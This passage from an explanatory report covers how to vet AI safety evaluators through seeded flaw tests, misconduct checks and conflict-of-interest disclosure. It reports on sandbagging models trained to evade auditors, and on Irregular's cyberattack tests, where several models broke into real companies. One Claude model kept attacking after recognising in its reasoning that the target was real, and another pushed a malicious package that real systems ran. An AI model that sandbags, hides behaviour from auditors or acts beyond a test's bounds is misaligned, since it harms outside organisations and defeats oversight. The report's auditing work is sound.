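| Shenoy and colleagues | 25 people, each with AI help | Whether a research project was corrupt, and how | 90 minutes per project | Little better than chance; 17% of planted flaws fully identified |

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), the auditing team looked for sandbagging models that its opponents had trained to be hard to catch. The opponents had also given some models harmless quirks, such as frequent double negatives, to attract suspicion. In the first phase, the team wrongly flagged all three models that were not sandbagging. In the second, it could also train the models, which helped it catch one it had missed.

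By contrast, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested an auditor on models with no training in concealment. The auditor does a similar job in Anthropic's real audits, so this comes close to a seeded test of a working evaluator. The automated agent caught only one of the three saboteurs on its own, so the auditor made a real contribution. But Treutlein and colleagues say the test covered only overt sabotage, and a perfect score on it doesn't show that he would catch a model that hides what it is doing.

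The contrast between one in five and five in five therefore reflects the difficulty of the tests at least as much as the skill of the people taking them. Sheshadri and colleagues found the same when AI agents did the auditing. With its best tool, their agent identified the hidden behaviour in 87 percent of attempts on models trained by one method, but the tool lost most of its advantage over ordinary chat on the models that were hardest to audit. A score such as "7 out of 10" can't be interpreted unless the examiner also reports how others did on the same ten tests.

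Seeded tests also tend to overstate evaluators' skill, because the evaluators know there may be something to find. Shenoy and colleagues told their auditors that each project had a 50 percent chance of being corrupt. If only 1 percent of real projects were corrupt and the auditors behaved the same way, fewer than 2 in 100 of their accusations would be right. On the job, an evaluator may also stop looking carefully after months of finding nothing. An examiner can reduce this problem by planting a flaw in routine work, if the evaluator has agreed to such tests in advance and nobody acts on the false result.

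### What seven out of ten means

Suppose Holm finds 7 of 10 planted flaws. Her true find rate, the share she would find over a very long series of similar tests, could be well above or below 70 percent. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values. With p for the share found, n for the number planted and z = 1.96 for 95 percent confidence, it is:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

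For 7 of 10, this gives 0.645 plus or minus 0.248, or about 40 to 89 percent, so she might miss most flaws or catch nearly all of them. If she had found 35 of 50, the range would be only 56 to 81 percent.

| Flaws found | Share found | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 10 | 20% | 6% to 51% |
| 5 of 10 | 50% | 24% to 76% |
| 7 of 10 | 70% | 40% to 89% |
| 9 of 10 | 90% | 60% to 98% |
| 35 of 50 | 70% | 56% to 81% |

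A test with ten flaws is too small to reliably rank evaluators of similar ability. If one evaluator finds 70 percent of flaws in the long run and another finds 50 percent, the weaker one will tie or beat the stronger about 24 percent of the time on a ten-flaw test, and about 2 percent of the time on a 50-flaw test. A ranking based on ten flaws each would therefore often put evaluators in the wrong order, and developers who chose from the top would be choosing partly on luck.

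Even these intervals are too narrow if the flaws resemble one another. A candidate who knows a particular trick may find five flaws that depend on it and miss five that don't, so the examiner learns little more from ten flaws of two kinds than from two flaws. The intervals also don't account for false alarms. A candidate who reports every oddity as a flaw will find all ten, so the examiner needs the clean systems and a separate score for them.

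Building fifty varied, realistic flaws would take a lot of work. Anthropic's hidden-objective model took several months to build, according to VentureBeat, and it contained only one objective. Few developers will do that for each contractor. Evaluators could all take the same test to reduce the work, but then the answers would be more likely to leak.

A small test is more useful for checking whether a candidate meets a minimum standard. If the job needs someone who finds at least half of the flaws, a candidate who finds 2 of 10 is very probably not good enough, and one who finds 9 very probably is. Holm found 7, which leaves more doubt, so the developer should test her on more flaws before depending on her to notice what others miss. She also invented her doctorate, and a better score would not resolve that problem.

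If two evaluators both meet the standard and the developer can't tell which is better, the developer may do best to hire both. Shenoy and colleagues gave auditors full credit for identifying a serious flaw and half credit for partly identifying it. A single auditor scored 25 percent on average, and two auditors' combined findings scored 38 percent. The combined findings of three people who each spent half an hour scored 39 percent, compared with 25 percent for one person who spent an hour and a half. These gains depend on somebody being able to tell correct findings from wrong ones, so the developer would also need staff with time to check each finding.

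## Finding out about past failures and misconduct

A seeded test measures what an evaluator can find today, but it won't reveal past failures or misconduct, such as losing a client's data or quietly withdrawing a report after someone spotted a mistake. A checker has to ask about these and verify the answers, because the people who know most about a failure often have good reasons not to disclose it.

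### Questions for an evaluation organisation

| Question | How to test the answer |
|---|---|
| Has anything you ran reached a system outside the agreed test? | Ask several past clients the same thing; try to reach the internet from inside the test environment |
| Have you withdrawn or corrected a finding? | Compare older copies of its published reports with the current ones; ask clients about corrections to private reports |
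| Has anyone accused you of leaking a client's information? | Ask past clients; search court records |
| Has a client ended a contract early? | Compare the client list on old copies of its website with today's, and call any client that has disappeared |
| Does any agreement stop you from answering these questions? | Ask to see the clause, with the other party's name removed |

The questions should describe events and avoid words like "incident", which an organisation can define to suit itself. They should also cover how the organisation would know if such an event had happened, because a report of no breaches means little if nobody reads the logs.

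It is best to get answers about past failures and misconduct in writing and make them part of the contract, with a duty to correct them if new facts emerge. A false answer then gives the client grounds to end the contract.

### How Irregular's tests reached real companies

The best-documented failure by an AI evaluator happened in 2026 at Irregular, a Tel Aviv firm that tests how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The firm started in 2023 as Pattern Labs, and its clients include Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google.

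Many of Irregular's tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into another machine on a simulated network and retrieve hidden information. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, a typical job involves thousands of simulations in 48 to 72 hours. In one scenario, the model helps a malicious employee of a medium-sized company get into a database without permission.

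In that scenario, the models' instructions described a closed simulation, but the test machines had a working internet connection. The fictional company also had the same name as a real website. Irregular normally checks invented names for such overlaps, but missed this one. Because of these two mistakes, models attacked the real site in a handful of runs.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the fullest description of the damage. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into real systems. In four of them, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the company with the matching name, took credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. It continued even after identifying the company as real in its written reasoning. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious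 package to a public software registry, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. In the last, an unreleased model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it worked out that the target was real.

EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026) reports that Anthropic later added a fourth case, from January 2026, and that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 changed a real website's database during a test in early July. An OpenAI model also exploited a real site whose name matched a fictional target.

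Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May. It guessed a password at one and found login details for the other two in public online records, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Google says Gemini stopped in each case after identifying the company as real.

### Who knew, and when

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
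| January to early July | Models break into real systems during Irregular's tests |
| 23–24 July | Anthropic searches its old test runs and finds three cases |
| 27 July | Anthropic tells Irregular and contacts the affected organisations |
| 29 July | Irregular tells OpenAI; it also tells Meta and Google in late July |
| 30 July | Anthropic tells the public |
| 4 August | OpenAI tells the public |
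| 5 August | Meta tells the public |
| 7 August | Irregular declines to say whether other clients were affected |
| 14 August | Irregular publishes its own account |
| September | Anthropic discloses the January case |
| 18 September | Google confirms its three cases after the Wall Street Journal reports them |

Anthropic began its search because OpenAI had just disclosed a separate event, the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic says neither it nor Irregular knew about the open connection before then, so the fault went unnoticed for about six months. Anthropic's earliest case was in January and Meta's was in July. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) dates all the incidents to May, which is correct only for Google's.

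Google told the three companies but not the public. It argued that no announcement was needed because its safety measures had worked, according to Financial Express' *How Google Gemini hacked 3 companies during AI safety tests*. That is a reasonable point about Gemini, but anyone thinking of hiring Irregular would still have wanted to know that its test environment had failed a fourth client.

### What a new client could have learned

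A fifth developer considering hiring Irregular in June could have asked every question in the table above and received honest, reassuring answers that were wrong. Irregular didn't know about the problem, and its clients would probably have given it good references. A technical check would have had a better chance of finding the problem, such as running a short program inside the test environment that tried to open an outside website. Anthropic lists checking every route to the internet before testing among the precautions that could have prevented the breaches.

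On 28 July, Irregular knew about Anthropic's cases, which were not yet public. It may not have been free to discuss them. An article in the Israeli newspaper Globes, *המודלים השתוללו ואלופי הדיבייט מת"א תפסו כותרות ראשיות בעולם*, reports that lawyers on all sides had to work out whether Irregular could legally share its logs even with the developers. But the new client could have asked, "Are you investigating a fault in any environment you would use for us?" Irregular could have answered that without naming anyone.

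By 7 August, three developers had come forward. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that when a journalist asked whether they were the only ones, Irregular replied that its investigation was continuing and it could not "go into further details". Irregular has since said that it had told all the affected developers in late July, so it already knew that Google was also affected. A client who took the refusal to mean "no others" would have been wrong. The client should have recorded "declined to answer" and then called Irregular's other known clients.

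Irregular's own account a week later didn't give the number of affected developers, and was misleading about it. Irregular wrote that it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers", but Google had said nothing publicly. Irregular may have meant only the customers in the main case it described, or Google may have insisted on confidentiality. Either way, a careful reader would have concluded that three developers were affected, when there were four.

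### Irregular's explanation

Irregular says the problem came from a single test scenario, was fixed before anyone disclosed it publicly, and did not lead to a breach of any customer's own systems. It says the breaches occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. They were hard to spot because the logs of a cyberattack test are full of attacks, so ordinary monitoring software flags almost everything.

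In November Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed the breaches on human error and time pressure. Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’* quotes him as saying the firm had solved the problem "during the same day where everything happened". He must have meant the day the breaches were discovered, since they were spread over months. Semafor reports that Irregular has since cut off internet access for the models it tests.

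Irregular's claim about a single scenario seems inconsistent with Anthropic's account, in which each of the first three cases involved a different scenario. The open connection could have been a common cause, but the matching name explains only one of the three. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, similarly objected in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that a shared root cause doesn't make several incidents into one. He also complained that Irregular's post had no dates, named nobody responsible for the fixes, and contained nothing an outsider could check.

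A report from the same month by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) shows what Irregular could have published. In late July, models in AISI's own tests took unauthorised actions on the live internet. AISI published the number of events, the models involved and the times of detection, and promised an independent review. According to OpenAI (2026), AISI counted 19 events, two of which involved an OpenAI model, and contained the activity within roughly an hour of detecting it.

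The developers disagree about who was at fault for the breaches. Meta's spokesman blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" (Griffin and Metz, *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*). Anthropic described a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular and said that both could have reviewed the logs more thoroughly. A checker who records the breaches simply as Irregular's fault is adopting Meta's account.

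OpenAI and Anthropic both said in August that they were still working with Irregular, according to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines*. The two companies know more about the failure than outsiders do, so this counts in Irregular's favour, though Irregular would also be hard to replace because few firms can do this work.

The open connection isn't a strong reason to avoid Irregular now, because a new client can test for it in minutes. The incomplete account in August is more worrying. Before signing, a new client should ask for a full count of affected runs, clients and outside organisations, with dates.

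### Questions for a person's former employers

For an individual, the checker should ask each former employer or client:

- When did this person work for you, and in what role?
- Did they leave during an investigation, or after a finding against them?
- Did you ever restrict their access, or withdraw or correct a report they wrote?
- Would you hire them again for the same work?
- Does any agreement or policy limit what you can tell me?

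The checker should question the candidate first and explain that the employers will be asked the same questions. People are probably more forthcoming when they expect someone to compare the answers. It also helps to ask a former manager and a former client separately, since they are less likely to share an interest in hiding a failure.

Specific questions work better than an open invitation to comment. Suppose a contractor billed for tests she never ran, and her client never found out. If invited to comment, the client would happily say she was reliable. But if the checker asks whether the client received the raw results of every test it paid for, someone there may look for them.

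### Why ordinary references stay silent

Many employers confirm only dates of employment and job titles. Saying nothing about misconduct usually carries very little risk, but a former employer that says someone made up results risks a defamation claim, and only the next employer benefits from the disclosure.

The law protects honest references better than many employers assume. In California, an employer who replies to a prospective employer without malice is legally protected for what it says about someone's job performance, including whether it would rehire them. But defending even a hopeless claim costs money. British employers can also be liable for careless references as well as malicious ones, as the House of Lords ruled in *Spring v Guardian Assurance* in 1994.

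Employers may also stay silent because of a settlement. When an employer and a departing employee settle a dispute, they often agree on a neutral reference, and the employer may promise not to discuss what happened. A checker who receives only employment dates should ask whether the employer gives only dates for everyone. If it does, the short reply is not evidence against the candidate.

A former employer's silence about misconduct can do serious harm. In 2001, a group of anaesthetists in Louisiana dismissed a colleague, Robert Berry, after he came to work impaired by drugs. Two of his former partners then wrote him glowing references, and the hospital where he had worked gave only the dates he had worked there. Kadlec Medical Center in Washington state relied on these replies, and a patient in Berry's care there suffered severe brain damage. Kadlec sued, and in 2008 a federal appeals court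 held that the partners could be liable for their misleading praise, but that the Louisiana hospital had no duty to volunteer what it knew.

Former staff may also be afraid to speak about their employer. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. The agreement also barred those who signed from mentioning that it existed.

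Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that the provision allowing it to do so should not have been in its documents. Within days, OpenAI removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and told former employees that it was releasing them from their promise not to disparage the company, unless the company had made the same promise to them. In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that other OpenAI agreements had discouraged staff from going to regulators.

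The terms mainly restricted criticism of OpenAI, but it can be hard to describe a colleague's failed safety test without criticising the company that relied on it. People with mutual agreements may still be bound. A checker should therefore ask former staff of any developer whether they are free to speak, though some may not be free to answer that question.

### Three systems that force disclosure

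Aviation, finance and medicine each have a system that requires employers to pass on some of what they would rather keep to themselves.

| | Pilot Records Database (US) | Regulatory references (UK finance) | National Practitioner Data Bank (US medicine) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Airlines, many other aircraft operators and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Regulated firms, when another regulated firm asks about a former employee in a covered role | Hospitals, malpractice insurers, licensing boards and some others |
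| What they report | Failed tests, training, drug and alcohol violations, discipline, reasons for leaving | Discipline for breaking conduct rules, findings of unfitness, other relevant facts | Malpractice payments, lost or restricted privileges, action against a licence |
| How far back | Airline records from August 2005; entries normally stay for the pilot's lifetime | Six years, with no limit for serious misconduct | September 1990; entries are permanent |
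| Who may look | The pilot and, with the pilot's consent, a prospective employer | The hiring firm | Hospitals, licensing boards, some other health bodies and the practitioner, but not the public |
| Right of reply | The pilot can dispute an entry, and the operator must investigate | The firm should normally let the person comment, but need not show them the reference | The practitioner can add a statement, dispute the report and ask for a federal review |

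Congress ordered the pilot database in 2010 in response to a Colgan Air crash near Buffalo, New York, that killed 50 people in February 2009. The plane came down after the captain responded wrongly to a stall warning. He had not told Colgan about all the flight tests he had failed. At the time, US airlines had to request five years of records from a pilot's former employers, but this didn't cover failed FAA tests. The FAA took until 2021 to issue the final rule, and operators had until September 2024 to add their oldest records.

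In 2019, while the FAA's database of pilot records was still overdue, an Atlas Air cargo plane crashed in Texas, killing all three people on board. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the first officer had hidden a history of training failures by leaving jobs off his applications. An airline could request records only from employers it knew about, so Atlas could not request them from the employers he left out. The board concluded that Atlas would have seen his record if the FAA had finished the database on time. There is little public evidence yet on how many reports operators fail to file.

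UK regulatory references began in 2017 with banks and insurers and now cover most financial firms. Under the rules, a firm may not sign an agreement that limits what it can disclose in a reference, so it can't agree to withhold misconduct from a reference in return for an employee leaving quietly. If it discovers serious misconduct within six years after someone has left, it must also correct the reference it gave.

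The references are confidential, so it is hard to measure what firms leave out, but there is indirect evidence of a problem. In 2024, the House of Commons Treasury Committee reported widespread misuse of non-disclosure agreements in finance, which silenced victims of harassment and left perpetrators free to continue their careers. If a firm never disciplines someone, it may also have no breach to report.

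The best evidence of under-reporting comes from the medical data bank. Before it opened, the federal government expected hospitals to send about 5,000 reports a year. The campaign group Public Citizen found that they had sent an average of about 650 a year over the first 17 years, and that 49 percent of hospitals had never reported anyone. It seems unlikely that all of those hospitals had nothing to report. Hospitals don't have to report restrictions that last 30 days or less, so they can easily discipline a doctor without the data bank recording it. The Louisiana hospital had not reported Berry to the data bank either.

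AI evaluation has no equivalent, though California's law on AI auditors provides for reports of misconduct. Developers could adopt parts of these systems by contract. An evaluation organisation could promise not to sign settlements that hide safety failures, and could give every departing employee a copy of what it will tell future employers.

A shared database run by AI developers would be more dangerous than one in which airlines report on pilots they employ, because developers would be reporting on third-party evaluators who criticize them. A developer could use a report to damage an evaluator who had published an unwelcome finding. Someone independent of the developers would need to run any such database, and the people reported on would need a right of reply at least as strong as the one doctors have.

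### Recording a contested dismissal

Even with a mandatory report, a checker can't tell who was right about a dismissal. For example, when OpenAI announced the dismissal of three researchers on 1 October 2026, it said that its investigation had found a pattern of misconduct, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. The company didn't specify what sensitive information they were accused of mishandling, or how.

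The Wall Street Journal reported that the three researchers OpenAI dismissed had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. According to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI dismisses 3 researchers over alleged data mishandling*, neither the organisation nor the material has been publicly identified. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Mishandling Of Sensitive Information* cites a BBC report that OpenAI had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns. CNBC reported that two of the three say they were dismissed over how they communicated with third-party evaluators.

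The two accounts could describe the same messages to an evaluator and differ only on whether those messages broke a rule. If so, the important questions are what the rule was at the time, whether a manager had approved the contact, and whether OpenAI had tolerated similar contact by others. OpenAI's November agreements with outside evaluators don't settle these questions, because they came afterwards.

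Suppose one of the three applies for a job at an evaluation organisation. The Journal published names, but OpenAI hasn't confirmed them, so the checker should first ask the candidate whether they were involved. The file could then read:

| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| Not in dispute | OpenAI ended the person's employment in the autumn of 2026 |
| Company's account | Mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures |
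| Candidate's account | In the candidate's own words, with the date they gave it |
| Not known | What the information was, who received it, what the rule said, who had approved the contact |
| Documents requested | Dismissal letter, the policy in force at the time, relevant messages if the candidate may lawfully share them |
| Status | Contested; reopen if a court rules or either side releases documents |

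Writing that the three employees were "dismissed for leaking" or "dismissed for talking to safety evaluators" would adopt either OpenAI's account or the competing one. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* reports that all three had recently posted about AI safety. The timing is a reason to ask about retaliation, but it is weak evidence on its own because other employees of AI companies had been posting similar warnings.

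An employer can often decide whether to hire a candidate without settling the candidate's dispute with OpenAI, by considering what it would do if each account were true. For a job analysing public models, it might hire the candidate either way. For a job with access to several developers' secrets, the decision would depend on which account is true, so the employer would need more evidence or could start the candidate in a role with less access. It could also ask every candidate what they would do if they thought a client was hiding a danger. A good answer would include the lawful ways to report it.

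### Telling error from concealment

Anyone who tests AI systems for long enough will make mistakes, so a history with no failures may only mean that nobody looked for them. For each mistake, the checker needs to know when the person or organisation discovered it, whom they told and how soon, whether they later said anything misleading, and whether they changed or deleted records.

The evidence suggests that Irregular's open connection was an honest error. Irregular told OpenAI quickly, two days after hearing from Anthropic. Its public statements in August were incomplete, and one was misleading, but there is no evidence that it hid the problem from affected clients or altered any records. The contractor who billed for forty tests, by contrast, knew her invoice was false when she sent it.

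A simple count of failures can favour those who search least for them. Anthropic has disclosed more cases involving Irregular than any other developer, but it also searched more than 140,000 runs and published what it found. A client that ranked the four developers by number of cases would partly penalise Anthropic for searching.

Evaluators face the same decision about whether to admit mistakes. Suppose an evaluator with ten clients discovers a serious mistake that nobody else has noticed. If it tells them, two will leave. If it hides the mistake, there is a 20 percent chance that somebody will find out and eight will leave. Hiding the mistake therefore loses 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 clients on average, compared with two for admitting it, so an evaluator that cares only about keeping clients will hide it.

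Clients can change that calculation by being more forgiving of evaluators who report their own mistakes. If only one client leaves after such a report, an evaluator loses fewer clients on average by owning up than by hiding the mistake. Better audits would also help. If the chance of discovery rose to 30 percent, an evaluator who hid a mistake would lose 2.4 clients on average. Punishing every failure more harshly, however it came to light, could make matters worse because evaluators would have more to lose by owning up.

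Aviation offers some evidence that people report more mistakes when they are protected from punishment. In 2001, Denmark passed a law that protected air traffic controllers from punishment for mistakes they reported, except in cases of gross negligence. Reports to the country's air traffic service rose from 15 in the previous year to 980 in the first year of the new system. The law also made reporting compulsory, so the protection can't explain the whole increase.

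The US has a similar rule for pilots. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it within ten days to a confidential system run by NASA. The waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents, and a pilot who has broken the rules in the past five years can't use it.

A developer could write much the same rule into its contracts with evaluators. It would agree not to end the contract over an honest mistake reported within, say, three days of discovery, but could still end it at once over a false statement, a deleted log or a late report. The evaluator should also have to tell other clients who used the same environment about the mistake, on terms agreed in advance so that lawyers don't have to settle them during an emergency. The developer could still stop a dangerous test immediately and drop an evaluator that kept making the same mistake.

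## Checking career and financial ties to the company assessed

An evaluator with proven skill and an honest record may still have reasons to judge a developer leniently. She may own its shares or hope to work there next year. Clients usually learn about such ties from a declaration of interests, a form on which evaluators list their connections to the company they assess. A blank form may mean that the evaluator has no ties, that she left one out, or that the questions were too narrow.

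### What a declaration should cover

Questions about ties to the company need to cover a set period in the past, because questions about current ties alone would miss a job that ended last month. Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) notes in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the journal *PNAS* uses 48 months. The same period would also suit evaluators' past jobs and consulting. Shares matter for as long as the evaluator holds them, even if they were acquired more than four years ago.

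| Tie | Period | Record that can confirm it | What the record may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job at the developer or a competitor | Four years | Personnel and payroll files | Unpaid advice |
| Consulting | Four years | Contracts, invoices, the developer's payments to suppliers | Work billed through another firm |
| Shares, options and promised shares | Now | The developer's shareholder register, brokers' statements | Holdings through private funds |
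| Job offers and talks | From the first conversation until a year after the report | The developer's recruitment files | Informal hints |
| Family jobs and shares | Now | The relative's own statement, backed by an employer or broker | Relatives the evaluator doesn't mention |
| Donors to the evaluator's organisation | Four years | Grant agreements, foundations' tax returns | Anonymous gifts, donors' private investments |

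Donors are the hardest to trace. Private foundations in the US must publish tax returns that list their grants and investments. But a wealthy donor can also give through a company or through an account at another charity, and neither route reveals what the donor personally owns.

The form should also list free access to models. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) classifies evaluators by who controls the resources they work with. It treats a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control for the grant's duration, but credits from a provider as only partly so, because the provider can withdraw them. METR, for example, should declare its free use of developers' models and who can end it.

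### Comparing the evaluator's list with the developer's

The developer's own files could confirm many of these ties. It may prefer a friendly evaluator, so its word isn't enough either, but a tie that both sides have on record stays hidden only if both leave it out. A check could run like this:

1. Name the developer and its direct competitors on the form, and ask about events, such as "Have you discussed a job with any of these companies since January 2023?"
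2. Get the evaluator's answers in writing, including every "no".
3. With her consent, ask the developer for every payment, share grant, interview and job offer that involved her.
4. Have someone who works for neither side compare the two lists. The board committee that receives the report could appoint this person.
5. Decide what to do about each tie. She might publish it, sell the shares or stay off this assessment.
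6. Repeat the questions on the day she signs the report, and ask the developer a year later whether it has hired her.

Suppose a biosecurity contractor answers "no" to a question on the form about whether she has a job offer from the developer. The recruitment files show two interviews in March and a plan to talk again after the model's launch. Her answer was true, since nobody had made her an offer, but the question was too narrow.

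The developer's list doesn't include her husband's shares, because he bought them through a private fund. She has to declare those herself, and a statement from the fund can then confirm the amount. If the stake is worth $400,000 and a critical finding delays the launch, cutting the developer's value by 5 percent, the household would lose $20,000, which may be more than she earns from the contract.

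Shares become harder to trace once a developer lists on a stock exchange. A private company generally knows who owns its shares, but brokers hold most listed shares in their own names for customers.

### Ties that leave no record

Records don't show whether an evaluator is friends with the head of the team she is assessing, or whether she would like to work there one day. Some disclosure policies deliberately leave friendships out. *Editorial standards and ethics*, from Transformer, a news site that covers AI, bars reporters from covering a company where their spouse works but doesn't require them to disclose friendships. This is practical because nobody can list every friend, but leaving them out is riskier for AI evaluators, who work in a small field where many people know one another.

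A manager can ask each evaluator privately whether she would find it hard to criticise anyone's work at the developer. If she names someone, a colleague can assess that person's team. A second evaluator with different ties can also read the raw results, which helps even when the first doesn't recognise her own bias.

METR has a test for cases that no rule covers. Its conflict-of-interest policy, which Bak-Coleman (2026) quotes in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, tells staff to write down the full details of any potential conflict, then consider whether a reasonable outsider who read them would trust the assessment materially less. This is a good question, but staff have to guess the outsider's answer. METR could get a better answer by showing the details to an actual outsider.

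### What AEF-1 requires

The nearest thing to common rules on these ties is AEF-1, a standard and checklist that the AI Evaluator Forum published in December 2025. The Forum is a network of evaluation organisations, founded and chaired by Transluce. AEF-1 covers access, resources, analytic autonomy and openness about methods, according to Adan and colleagues. On conflicts of interest, Bak-Coleman quotes or describes these requirements:

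- The developer must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator.
- The evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation.
- The evaluator must disclose any equity stake that a competitor of the developer holds in it.
- The evaluator must state whether staff on the evaluation "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors".

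SecureBio, which helped develop AEF-1, has published how it complies. It sometimes asks for-profit firms to cover its costs and discloses in each public report whether it received funding. It never accepts money that depends on the results.

Evaluators fill in the AEF-1 checklist about themselves, so a reader who doubts an answer has to check it. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), proposes that evaluators signal potential conflicts of interest, which also depends on evaluators disclosing them first.

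### The open letter of 18 September 2026

The AI Evaluator Forum went further in *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that more than 100 people signed. The letter would exclude any organisation that AI companies own or govern, that has "other significant commercial business" with them, or that accepts payment contingent on its findings. It also calls for evaluators to have full editorial control, protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that would continue after an unflattering report.

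The ban on other business is stricter than the AEF-1 clauses Bak-Coleman quotes, which require an evaluator to be free of the developer's control and to disclose its conflicts. However, the letter is no more precise about individuals. It requires evaluators to "disclose and mitigate" conflicts but sets no look-back period for past jobs and doesn't mention job offers or relatives.

The letter names no body to check compliance. It calls for such conditions to be increasingly "standardized, codified, and enforced", which implies that enforcement is still weak.

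### Bak-Coleman's charges against the text

Bak-Coleman argues that an evaluator could satisfy AEF-1 and still have serious conflicts of interest. In his invented example, a man leaves the AI company he founded with his sister, gives her his shares and sets up an evaluation organisation with money from their father's charity. The father also invests in the company. During the evaluation, the sister offers her brother a well-paid job. According to Bak-Coleman, no specific prompt in the checklist would catch any of this.

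| Charge | What AEF-1 requires | Does the charge hold? |
|---|---|---|
| It misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers | An answer about simultaneous employment, plus the general duty to disclose | Yes for the specific question; the general duty could cover all three |
| A competitor could control the evaluator | No control by the developer; disclosure of a competitor's stake | Yes, though a reader would learn of the stake |
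| It is lax about family, friends and colleagues | The general duty | Yes for a sister's shares, unless the evaluator considers them relevant |
| It can't deal with the hope of future access | No control by the developer | Yes, but no declaration could remove that hope |
| Donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies | The general duty | Partly; the evaluator decides whether a donor's stake is relevant |

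The best defence of AEF-1 is therefore the general duty to disclose, and one of Bak-Coleman's cases shows that it can work. In its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, METR answered "No" to the checklist question on simultaneous employment, although one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job. The question didn't cover the talks, but METR reported them in the assessment's disclosures section, which is Bak-Coleman's source. Disclosure doesn't remove the conflict, though, and a stricter rule would have taken that evaluator off the assessment.

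Tom Cunningham's case is more damaging to AEF-1. He left OpenAI for METR, which credits him in a report that evaluated OpenAI, and Bak-Coleman says the report's checklist doesn't mention his recent job at OpenAI. Bak-Coleman also names Luke Hewitt, who consulted for OpenAI on persuasion risks and later co-wrote a Transluce report covering OpenAI's GPT-4o model. Both cases show that an accurate answer to a narrow question can leave out what a reader would want to know, though neither shows that anyone softened a finding.

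The charge about competitors concerns Goodfire. Anthropic invested in it in April 2025, and OpenAI chose it as an embedded assessor in November 2026. If Anthropic still has the stake, an investor in Goodfire could gain from a harsh report on OpenAI. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. The letter would bar Goodfire if the stake amounts to ownership, but it doesn't specify how large a stake would count.

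American heart specialists have a workable rule for such cases. According to Bak-Coleman, a guideline panel member with ties to a maker of a competing drug may join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations affected. Similarly, an evaluator with a stake in a competitor could explain how a system works while someone else writes the conclusions.

Bak-Coleman describes billionaires who invest in AI companies and also fund charities that support evaluators. He expects the reply that some of them have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles. That would end the donor's personal profit, but a charity that holds AI shares has more to give away when they rise. The influence on any one report is still indirect, and his posts don't identify a finding that a donor changed. His argument is mainly about whether the public will trust the arrangement, and an undisclosed stake damages that trust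 even if the donor never contacts the evaluator.

Bak-Coleman reports only one response from the Forum's side. After his first post, people involved in the project pointed him to AEF-1, and he replied in his second post. A revision of AEF-1 could address most of his charges by adding a few questions about jobs and consulting in the past four years, any talks about a job, relatives' shares and major donors' stakes.

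### Accenture and Anthropic

Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator on the day the Forum published its letter. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which includes red-teaming models and testing their safeguards. Anthropic said in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in building capacity over five years.

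Anthropic and Accenture already did a lot of business together. In December 2025 they set up a joint group to train about 30,000 Accenture staff. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and Accenture Team to Help Businesses Deploy AI* quotes Dario Amodei calling the use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, by tens of thousands of Accenture developers "our largest ever deployment". Anthropic also announced a joint product for heads of corporate IT departments, and Accenture advertises a cybersecurity platform that the two companies launched together.

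Accenture therefore clearly fails the letter's condition on other commercial business. It shows no sign of failing the conditions on ownership or payment for favourable findings. The AEF-1 clauses would probably allow the arrangement if Accenture disclosed its ties, since being a customer and sales partner doesn't put it under Anthropic's control.

The stricter US rules for financial auditors generally bar an auditor from direct business relationships with a company it audits, but allow it to buy the company's products as an ordinary customer. Accenture's use of Claude Code might fit that exception, but selling joint products with Anthropic would not.

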